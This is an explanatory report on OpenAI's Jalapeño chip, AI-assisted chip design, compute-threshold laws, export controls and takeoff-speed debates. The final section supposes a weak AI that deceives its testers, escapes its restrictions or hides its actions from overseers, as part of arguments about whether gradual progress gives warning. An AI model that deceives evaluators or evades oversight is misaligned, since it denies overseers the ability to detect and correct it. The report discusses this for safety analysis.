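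The secret Monero miners showed that a small project can be hidden, but hiding one big enough to matter to a leading AI developer would be much harder. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño. A set of 128 chips and the computers that control them draws about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power about 80,000 chips. An order of that size uses factory space, memory and electricity that suppliers, investors and competitors already track.

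### Jalapeño's nine months

OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance ASIC. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* also calls the pace extremely fast. But the figure depends on the starting point. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's conference talk, counts the nine months from the first RTL code, after the team had worked out an architecture. Shan and colleagues count from the first hiring and get about 16 months.

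| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the team |
| Late 2024 | The team has an architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | Engineers write the first RTL, and OpenAI's nine months begin |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| First half of 2026 | First chips run models in the lab |
| August 2026 | A corrected version is in the factory |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans to install the first systems |
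| End of 2027 | Most of the planned production |

Both counts end at tape-out, less than halfway through the project. SemiAnalysis's schedule puts most of the production about three and a half years after the first hiring and two years after tape-out. Axios reports that OpenAI expects only a limited number of systems in 2026. Even if the team had finished the design on its first day, OpenAI would have waited about two years for large numbers of chips.

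The sources disagree about when the first chips came back. According to OpenAI's timeline, its coding model was running on one in early 2026, but Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that the team had had real chips for only three months. That would mean the first chips arrived in May, six months after tape-out. The first version worked well enough for OpenAI to publish results from it, and the corrected version should do about 25% more work per watt.

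In August OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production, which means checking that it can be made reliably and run for years. It was also improving the software and testing more models on the chip. Problems at this stage can cause delays, as they did for Butterfly Labs, whose mining chip used far more power than planned.

Nvidia taped out its Rubin GPU only a month before OpenAI taped out Jalapeño, and Rubin systems were starting to reach customers by August 2026. OpenAI hoped to install its first Jalapeño systems about four months later. Nvidia could deliver sooner because it already had factory capacity, customers and a supply chain. A newcomer whose chip is only slightly better than the incumbent's may lose its technical lead before it can sell in volume.

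### What AI did in the design

People directed the design, and OpenAI's models worked on parts of it. OpenAI says the models tried alternative circuits, shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and checking, and improved the arithmetic circuits. Futurum quotes Richard Ho, OpenAI's hardware chief, as saying that engineers start "hundreds" of AI agents overnight. The agents run checks, read the logs, work out what went wrong, and adjust the design software's settings.

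At the conference, OpenAI reported a 56% improvement over a human baseline on a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers. The larger unit containing such circuits improved less. Shan and colleagues report that AI shrank the matrix unit, which multiplies blocks of numbers, by 10% and another set of arithmetic circuits by 8%. OpenAI didn't specify the voltage, temperature or manufacturing conditions behind these figures, and circuits are easier to shrink under some conditions than others.

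Estimates of the time saved on OpenAI's chip vary widely. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC that the amount "was very surprising to us," according to All About Circuits. In an interview described in *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), he said engineers gave AI models components they had already optimized, and the models took weeks off the schedule by using a lot of computing to search for better settings. A summary of Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, says OpenAI halved the typical development time.

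Jalapeño took about a year from concept, compared with the 18 to 24 months that Futurum counts from the same stage. That would be a saving of a third to a half, and the saving would be smaller still if measured from the first hiring. Halving is about right if nine months is compared with 18 to 24, but the nine months start after the concept. AI doesn't account for all of the saving, because Broadcom brought years of experience with Google's TPUs and had already developed the packaging and networking. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the same team would have needed without AI.

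Futurum concludes that the nine-month schedule may be hard to repeat, because the project needed a leading AI developer that knew its own workloads, Broadcom's existing technology and OpenAI's private tools. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have struggled with their AI chips despite working on them for much longer. OpenAI's second chip will be a better test, since reaching tape-out in nine months or less would show that the speed can be repeated.

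### Other evidence on AI-assisted design

*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published in November 2026, describes OpenAI's further work with GPT-6 Astra. The model improved existing processor cores based on RISC-V, a free standard for processor instructions, and OpenAI also had it design a core from a written specification. OpenAI was using the same approach on AMD's hardware. Designing a core goes beyond adjusting finished components, but a small core is much simpler than a leading AI chip, and production requires more steps than writing a design.

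Google has reported similar gains on small parts of a design. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to code and a program tests them, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimized heavily. Google planned to use the new circuit in a TPU. Nvidia's Dally has said that moving the company's library of basic circuits to a new generation of transistors used to take about ten people most of a year, and that an AI system running on a couple of GPUs could do most of it in days.

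The longest dispute in the field is over AlphaChip, a Google system that learns where to place large blocks of circuits on a chip. Google published the method in *Nature* in 2021 and has used it for several generations of TPU. A group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce it in 2023 and found that older methods and commercial software often gave better layouts. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who has worked for the software company Synopsys, argued that Google's comparisons were unfair and its evidence incomplete.

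Google's researchers replied that Kahng's group had skipped the stage in which the system trains on the designs of other chips, and had given it far less computing power. They also pointed to the TPUs that use the system's layouts. Those TPUs show that the method is good enough for Google, but not how much better its layouts are than the alternatives. Outsiders have trouble settling such questions, or checking the claims about Jalapeño, because companies keep their designs secret.

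These results cover circuit design, layout and checking. Faster work on all three could bring tape-out forward by many months, but wafers would still take months to pass through the factory. AI could also shorten the later stages by diagnosing faults sooner or writing the chip's software while the chip is in production. It would help less with a shortage of memory or a wait for electricity.

### When the method changes before the chip ships

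OpenAI started hiring for Jalapeño in mid-2024, before it had released a reasoning model. By the time most of the chips arrive, its models will have shifted to long reasoning and then to agents, so even a chip perfectly suited to its 2024 workload could be a poor fit by 2027.

AI models can outgrow a chip within a few years, as happened to the British startup Graphcore. Its first chip, released in 2018, kept everything in about 300 megabytes of on-chip memory, which suited many neural networks of the day. Two years later, GPT-3's weights alone needed about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Graphcore's later machines added slower external memory, but the company never won much of the market, and the Japanese group SoftBank bought it in 2024. The growth of models was only part of the reason, because Graphcore also had problems with its software and with competition from Nvidia.

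The longer a design must stay fixed before volume production, the more likely developers are to adopt a method the chip handles badly. If the chance of that is one in five each year, a design fixed for two years has a 64% chance of still being suitable, and one fixed for three years has a 51% chance. AI-assisted design can reduce the risk by letting engineers finalize the design later. ServeTheHome reports that Jalapeño's team made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL.

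OpenAI also limited the risk by keeping the chip programmable. With AI writing much of the code, the team got three models that weren't in its original plans running well within two months. Each new family of models still needs new software, but that takes much less time than a new chip.

A plateau would favour a specialized chip if developers kept using the same methods, but they might start trying new ones instead. If a new method restarted progress, a chip designed for the old one could arrive just as developers stopped needing it.

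### The chip-technology loop

The delays matter even more if AI is to improve its own hardware repeatedly. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organization Forethought, analyse three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development:

- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model.
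- In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. Bringing new technology into factories takes months, and making a large stock of new chips takes many months.
- In the chip-production loop, robots build and run more factories. New factories take years.

They expect the loops to start in that order because AI developers can automate their own software work most easily and see its results soonest. When software gains ran out, developers would turn to whatever improvements would arrive next soonest, such as chip designs that existing factories can make.

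Their estimate of how long it takes to make the chips is based on Nvidia's sales. A factory can start making a new design within weeks. But Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, so if revenue tracks the number of chips, the industry takes about a year to make as many as it has ever made before. This estimate is rough because revenue also rises when prices do. A developer could get enough chips for its own largest training runs sooner by taking a bigger share of the output.

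That year reduces the effect of even a large jump in chip performance. If the world's existing AI computing power is one unit, factories would normally add another unit in the next 12 months, for a total of two. If they switched at once to a chip ten times as good, they would add ten units, for a total of 11, or 5.5 times what it would otherwise have been. If only a tenth of production switched, the total would be 2.9 units, or 1.45 times as much. If one developer received all the new chips, its computing power would grow by a much larger factor than the world's.

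Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the chip-technology loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 65%. The test is whether doubling the research effort more than doubles the performance of chips. If it does, the better chips can run more than enough AI researchers to make the next doubling come sooner. In the simplest economic model of this process,

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

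where r is the number of times performance doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If r is 1, the pace stays the same, and if r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

In the historical data that Davidson and colleagues use, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research came with about five doublings of computing per dollar. They lower that figure because AI would at first replace only the thinking, while past research also used more laboratories and equipment, and because chips are now closer to their physical limits. They are 65% confident that the adjusted figure, r, would still be above 1, though they call the numbers very rough.

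The estimate assumes that AI does all the chip industry's intellectual work, and that regulation, conflict and other human obstacles don't interfere. OpenAI's models did only part of the work on one chip, Jalapeño, so it isn't an example of the loop in operation. The five doublings also come from decades in which shrinking transistors provided much of the gain. If transistors contribute less in future, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff expect, those decades may be a poor guide to later gains.

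Davidson and colleagues also estimate that the loop could improve chips about 100-fold within the current technology and about a million-fold in total. The lower figure draws on an Epoch AI study of the energy limits of ordinary transistors. For the higher one, they assume that engineers approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Nvidia's H100 performs 9 trillion operations per joule by Dally's figure, so each operation uses about 40 million times that minimum. If an operation has to erase a few dozen bits, there is room for about a million-fold improvement, which agrees with their estimate, but nobody knows how to build a chip that gets close to the limit.

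A hundredfold improvement in performance per dollar would take about 11 and a half years at the 49% a year that Epoch AI reports. The gain in capability may be less impressive. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing. A hundredfold better chip would provide two-thirds of such a step, and a tenfold better chip one-third.

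One of their scenarios resembles the claim that chips could restart stalled progress. Rapid gains from software slow down after a roughly thousandfold improvement, and progress later resumes through better chips, more factories or both. But they expect the recovery to start somewhat slowly because of the delays, and to become extremely fast only later.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, the group that looked for jumps in chess ratings, measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate arrive at once. For a quantity that grows by a steady percentage,

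years gained = log(size of the jump) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

AI Impacts treats a jump of at least ten years of progress as substantial. Across several dozen historical trends, it found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and 53 whose jumps were smaller or less certain. The large ones included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps are rarer in technology generally than in this sample.

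The same tenfold improvement in a chip looks very different depending on which trend it interrupts. The table includes older growth rates for comparison.

| Quantity | Growth a year | Years of progress in a tenfold gain | Gain worth ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip efficiency (older estimate) | 1.35 times | 7.7 | 20 times |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 5.8 | 54 times |
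| Training computation (older estimate) | 4.1 times | 1.6 | 1.3 million times |
| Training computation, since 2020 | 5 times | 1.4 | 10 million times |
| Effective compute | 10 times | 1.0 | 10 billion times |

A chip ten times as good as its rivals would fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold even on the slowest trend in the table. For training computation, it would equal less than two years of progress, because developers already increase their computing power several-fold each year by buying more chips. A chip that can only run models, not train them, would give developers less than the full tenfold gain.

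These figures assume the chip is ten times as good as ordinary chips when it arrives. If it took three and a half years to arrive, as Jalapeño is expected to, progress in ordinary chips would cut a planned tenfold advantage to about 2.5-fold, a lead of a little over two years.

During a plateau with flat budgets, the same tenfold gain in training computation would equal 5.8 years of progress at the plateau's pace, but still only 1.4 years at the faster pace before it. The chip could therefore look like a sudden jump to people used to slow progress, and like a return to normal to those who remembered the earlier pace.

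## Rules triggered by amounts of computing

A chip that trained AI models ten times as fast would still perform the same number of operations to train a given model. Several laws set a limit on that number, called a compute threshold, above which a model or its developer has extra legal duties. Developers can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

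### Thresholds in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the lowest thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and poses a "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties. The provider can dispute this presumption. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also impose the stricter duties on a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it is as capable as the leading ones.

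California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). Some of its duties apply to every developer above the threshold, but Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a frontier model, but it was not yet in force in December 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final version in March. The state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

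| Rule | Trigger | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10²³ FLOP, as a guide | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Document the model, follow a copyright policy, summarize the training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The same | Also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft |
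| California SB 53, all frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | Publish a report when releasing a model, report safety incidents |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, and revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | Also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks |
| New York RAISE Act | The same as California | January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports |

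Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Illinois law also requires developers to have outsiders evaluate their models.

No federal law sets a threshold of this kind. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and most of the state bills adopted that figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objected in October 2026 that the bill would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley.

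### What developers have to count

Developers have to count computing beyond the main training run. In California, this includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). For the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, developers generally have to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. A developer who generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10 has to count the computing for all 100.

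The company in the software example would therefore probably have to count the programs that failed as well as those that worked. They would be part of training even if the company generated them on a chip that only runs models.

The EU guidelines let developers estimate the total by any method that is accurate to within 30%, and describe two common ones. A developer can start from the hardware:

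operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

Or, for the commonest kind of large language model, the developer can ignore the hardware and start from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The second formula gives 10²⁵ operations for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on about 17 trillion tokens. This method is useful for unusual chips because its result doesn't depend on how a chip does its arithmetic.

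### The same training run on faster chips

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations on 50,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the peak 16-bit speed of an Nvidia H100. Together, the chips perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run takes 5 million seconds, or 58 days. The same run takes less than six days on chips ten times as fast.

The table adds the cost of renting the chips at $2.50 an hour each, the price of an H100 in Jaffe and Sherburn's study. It assumes that the faster chips rent for the same price.

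| Training operations | Time on 50,000 chips | Time on chips ten times as fast | Rental cost | Cost on the faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1.4 hours | 8 minutes | $170,000 | $17,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 5.8 days | 14 hours | $17 million | $1.7 million |
| 10²⁶ | 58 days | 5.8 days | $174 million | $17 million |

The developer has the same duties in both cases because the number of operations is the same. But far more companies can afford $17 million than $174 million. The saving would probably be smaller at first, since a company with a much better chip can charge more for it, as ASICMiner did with its early mining machines.

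Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that when training gets cheaper, more developers can reach a given level of capability, but the richest can also train better models than before. They expect the richest to discover dangerous capabilities first, which would give governments some time to prepare before others catch up. A specialized chip would lengthen that period if one company kept it to itself and shorten it if it were on general sale.

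Faster training also leaves regulators less time to act. In the EU, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, but a six-day run that started soon after the estimate could finish before the notice was due. A 10²⁵ run on a cluster this size could already do so. California's release reports are less affected because developers publish them when a model comes out. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months, which is enough time for about fifteen six-day runs.

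A leading developer would probably still train for 58 days and use 10²⁷ operations. Fixed thresholds would then cover a growing share of models. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's data in May 2026 included three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These are minimum counts, because developers often don't publish enough information to estimate how many operations a model used.

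Legislators anticipated some of this. The Commission can change the EU threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and a California agency has to review the state's definitions every year. Cryptographers went further in 1996 by recommending keys long enough to withstand chips that nobody had built yet.

### What the count misses

The largest omission from training compute thresholds is inference after training. A cheaper inference chip lets a model reason for longer or make more attempts without adding to its training compute. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that training thresholds would lose much of their value if developers came to rely on inference for further gains.

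Speed alone can also change what an existing model can do. A model that takes a month to complete a piece of research could finish it in a day on a chip 30 times as fast. Providers of models already above the EU threshold have to keep assessing risks for as long as the models are in use, so they should take such a change into account. For a model below the threshold, the Commission would have to notice the change and decide whether to designate the model. Its list of criteria includes a model's size, test results and number of users, but not how fast or cheaply people can run it.

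In the EU, developers count every arithmetic operation equally toward the threshold, whether it uses 32 bits or 4. A chip can do many more 4-bit operations for the same energy, so a developer using them reaches the threshold with less money and electricity. Each 4-bit operation is also less precise and may contribute a little less to training. Counting all operations equally keeps the rule simple and, if anything, brings more models under it.

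Custom chips could make it less obvious what counts as an operation. Taalas says that one transistor in its chip both stores a weight and multiplies by it, and other designers do arithmetic inside the memory or with continuously varying currents. SB 53 covers both whole-number and floating-point operations, while the AI Act refers only to floating-point ones. The formula based on parameters and tokens avoids most of these problems for today's language models, but regulators would need a new formula if a different kind of model replaced them.

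Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, providers in the EU don't have to count the computing used in experiments that improve a model only through lessons learned by humans. People directed nearly all AI research when the guidelines were written. In an improvement loop, AI systems would run many of the experiments and learn from them, and the guidelines don't explain whether those experiments would count. The answer would matter more if a chip made experiments cheap.

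Legislators have also disagreed about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output. An early version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models separately. CSIS suggests that New York dropped that provision because other techniques might also produce small but powerful models. In the EU, developers need not count the computing used to train the larger model towards the smaller one's total.

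### Sara Hooker's case against thresholds

Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, ran the AI company Cohere's research lab when she wrote *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between computing and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed number to be useful. Better data, better training methods and more computing when a model is used have all let small models beat much larger ones.

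One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the model that Taalas built into its chip. It outperformed Falcon 180B, an Abu Dhabi model released seven months earlier with more than twenty times as many parameters. By the EU's formula, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, about a fifth of Falcon's roughly 3.8 × 10²⁴. Both were below the 10²⁵ threshold, so the example shows how quickly the computing needed for a given capability can fall, but not that the threshold would miss a dangerous model.

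Hooker also objects that governments gave little justification for the numbers they chose. When the paper appeared, no publicly known model had reached Biden's 10²⁶ threshold. If governments use thresholds, Hooker would prefer that they adjust them as the field changes, for example by covering a fixed percentage of the most computing-intensive models, and combine them with other measures of risk.

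In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter. Models above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, and test results would determine what happened next. Heim and Koessler agree that training computation is an imperfect measure of risk, and they oppose using it alone to decide which precautions a developer must take.

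They argue that nothing else works as well for this purpose. Training computation tends to rise with capability, developers know it in advance, and outsiders can check it against chips and electricity use. A computing threshold also exempts the great majority of developers, who use far less. A regulator who relied on tests alone would have to test thousands of models or guess which ones needed it.

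Much of the disagreement is about whether the first model with a dangerous new ability is likely to be one of the largest. If it is, a filter that catches the largest models works, even if smaller ones gain the same ability a year later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, took a position close to Heim and Koessler's. It described computing as the most attractive measure of what a model costs to build, but recommended that regulators usually combine it with other measures.

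If specialized chips mainly make inference cheaper, they support Hooker's position, because capability would grow in a way that measures of training compute don't capture. If they make training cheaper, training compute remains a good guide to which models are the largest, which supports Heim and Koessler, but a fixed threshold goes out of date sooner.

### Capability tests, spending and rules for companies

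The main alternatives are to regulate models by what they can do, what they cost, or who makes them. A chip that cut the cost of training to a tenth would affect each approach differently.

| Trigger | Example | Effect of the cheaper chip | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | AI Act, SB 53 | The same run is still covered | Misses gains from inference |
| Training cost | Federal bill of July 2026 | A $174 million run now costs $17 million and drops below a $100 million limit | The limit depends on chip prices |
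| Tested capability | The Commission's power to designate models | A dangerous model is still covered | Needs a finished model and reliable tests |
| Company size | SB 53's revenue test | Large companies are still covered, but small newcomers may not be | Size is a poor guide to what a company is building |

Better chips cause the clearest problem for rules triggered by spending. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a bill that would let the US government order the developer of a dangerous model to slow it down or shut it off. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train. If better chips cut training costs tenfold, a developer could train a model that the bill now covers for well under that amount.

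California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set thresholds for both computing and cost. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing. A company that used its own custom chip might have had no market price to apply. But a cost threshold keeps small developers exempt as computing gets cheaper, which was one reason legislators liked it.

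Capability tests come closest to measuring what worries governments. Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, and a test could identify such models. Tests would also show the effect of a faster inference chip if testers gave the model as much time and as many attempts as its users could give it. Testers might need to repeat tests they ran before the chip arrived.

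The US government has already reacted to a model's capability without any threshold. CSIS reports that after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The order that followed in June only set up a voluntary scheme, and the model was already finished by then. Capability tests can delay a release, but they usually come too late to affect training or to stop thieves from wanting the model.

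The EU's underlying legal standard is relative. A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. During a plateau, that level would hardly rise. If a new chip then let one developer jump ahead, models that used to match the leader might no longer meet the standard, although they would be as dangerous as before.

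In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating whole companies once they spend something like $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that risk depends on everything a developer does, including its security, experiments and use of unreleased models, so the amount of computing used to train one model is the wrong trigger.

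This approach handles inference well. If a large developer bought a million inference chips and used them for research, the rules would apply to that work even if the developer never trained another model. But a cheap chip could let a small company train a leading model. SB 53 deals with this by using both kinds of trigger. A startup that spent $17 million on a 10²⁶-operation training run would still have to publish a report and disclose safety incidents, but it would be exempt from the duties that apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

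CSIS describes a Michigan bill that would cover a model costing more than $5 million if its developer had spent over $100 million on computing in the previous 12 months. The bill appears to be aimed at cheap models like DeepSeek R1, whose reported cost of about $6 million left out the many experiments that led to the model.

### How export controls define a powerful chip

US export controls regulate the chips themselves, so they measure speed instead of a total number of operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses two figures:

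total processing performance = peak trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance of about 15,800. Counting 16-bit operations gives the same result, because the chip does half as many. Dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 19. The strictest controls apply to data-centre chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. The density limit keeps buyers from assembling the same computing power from many small but advanced chips.

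These figures measure arithmetic, but how fast a chip generates text for one user depends mainly on how quickly its memory delivers data. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China under the 2023 limits, has about a seventh of the H100's processing performance. But its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, versus 3.35 for the standard H100, so it can generate text for one user at least as fast. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025.

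Regulators now use memory speed as well. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), officials consider some sales to China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory delivers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits. To qualify, a chip must also already be on sale in the US, an independent American lab must check its performance, and the total sent to China can't exceed half of what US customers have received. Sales of more powerful chips face a presumption of denial.

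Most specialized inference chips exceed at least one limit. OpenAI's Jalapeño reads 15,400 gigabytes a second from memory, more than twice what the January rule allows. The memory limit covers only DRAM, the kind in separate memory chips, so it excludes the fast on-chip memory that Cerebras and Groq use, but their chips are still subject to the arithmetic limits. Groq's first chip scored 6,000 by the company's own peak figure, above the limit of 4,800, and a Cerebras wafer exceeds that limit many times over.

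Taalas's HC1 fits the definitions least well. Generating 16,960 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 270 trillion operations a second, roughly a seventh of an H100's 8-bit peak. Yet the chip answers one user tens of times faster than an Nvidia B200. Its arithmetic score is a poor measure of its usefulness, which depends almost entirely on the model built into it. Exporting a chip with a secret leading model in its wiring would also export that model. The US created a control on some model weights in January 2025 but never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026.

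The same November rule addressed customers who use chips over the internet. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies from China and certain other countries. That equals about 760 H100s, which would need over ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations at the speed in the earlier example. If chips became ten times as fast, 76 would reach the limit. A rule based on speed therefore adjusts automatically as chips improve, although arithmetic speed still isn't the same as inference speed.

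### Factories and memory makers as a control point

Defenders of computing-based rules also answer the worry about custom chips by noting that these chips come from the same few suppliers as GPUs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that governments can control computing more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects that only a handful of companies can make. OpenAI designed the Jalapeño chip for its own use but still depends on TSMC's factories and on one of the three main makers of stacked memory.

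The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) already requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless its designer is on an approved list or the chip meets other conditions. The presumption applies whether the designer calls the chip a GPU, an inference processor or something new. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed those conditions in November for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips.

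A case from 2024 shows why the US wanted such a rule. The research firm TechInsights found a part made by TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC was not allowed to supply. News reports traced the part to an order from Sophgo, a chip designer affiliated with the mining-machine company Bitmain, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. A factory can block a custom chip only if it knows who the chip is for and what it does.

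The control is weaker for some specialized chips than for GPUs. Chips that keep a model's weights on the processor don't need stacked memory, so the memory makers can't block their production. Groq's first chip used a 14 nm process, which is available from more factories than the newest processes are. China also has its own advanced factories, though they trail TSMC's. The better a custom design suits its task, the more easily it can make up for older manufacturing, as ASICMiner's did.

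These controls also apply only to exports. If a US developer designed a chip that restarted AI progress, TSMC could make it and the developer could install it in the United States without crossing any threshold in the export rules. The US government could use the factories to learn about such a chip early and to limit it, but no current US rule does this.

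## Safety plans that count on gradual progress

Many AI safety plans assume that each new system will be only somewhat more capable than the last, so developers can find and fix problems in weak systems before they build strong ones. If a new chip suddenly restarted progress, developers could skip some of the systems in between.

### What slow takeoff means

Under the usual definition, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published in 2018, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so it takes more than 20 years to double, and by this definition no takeoff had begun by December 2026. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast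 takeoff about a one in three chance.

Slow progress in this sense could still feel very fast. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He gives a 50% chance that it takes less than three years and a 10% chance that it takes less than three months.

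A slow takeoff should provide warning signs, because a weak system that deceives its testers or escapes its restrictions does limited damage and shows developers what to fix. Slow progress should also leave time to test each generation before the next arrives. Developers could then use AI systems they already understand to help make stronger ones safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued against Christiano in their debate, doubts that small changes in technology lead to small changes in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions might behave well because people would catch it misbehaving, but it might not once it could hide all of them. Yudkowsky also expects governments and companies to ignore many of the warnings. If he is right, a sudden jump would reduce safety less than supporters of gradual progress fear, because gradual progress would help less than they hope.

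*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that sudden jumps in a technology usually happen for one of two reasons. Either nothing works until every part is in place, as with nuclear weapons, or few people have been trying, as with early aircraft. Bitcoin mining chips fit the second case, but AI chips already attract enormous effort, so a similar jump is less likely.

### Tests at set intervals

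The leading developers have published frameworks that commit them to testing their models for dangerous abilities. The early versions set the intervals between tests partly in effective compute. The table compares those versions with later ones from Anthropic (July 2026), OpenAI (April 2025) and Google DeepMind (2025).

| Developer | Original interval | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months | A risk report every three to six months, and extra analysis of significantly more capable models |
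| OpenAI | Every twofold increase, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Tests of new frontier models, and of existing ones after significant changes in how people can use them |
| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning | Regular tests, with alert levels that leave a margin before the next test |

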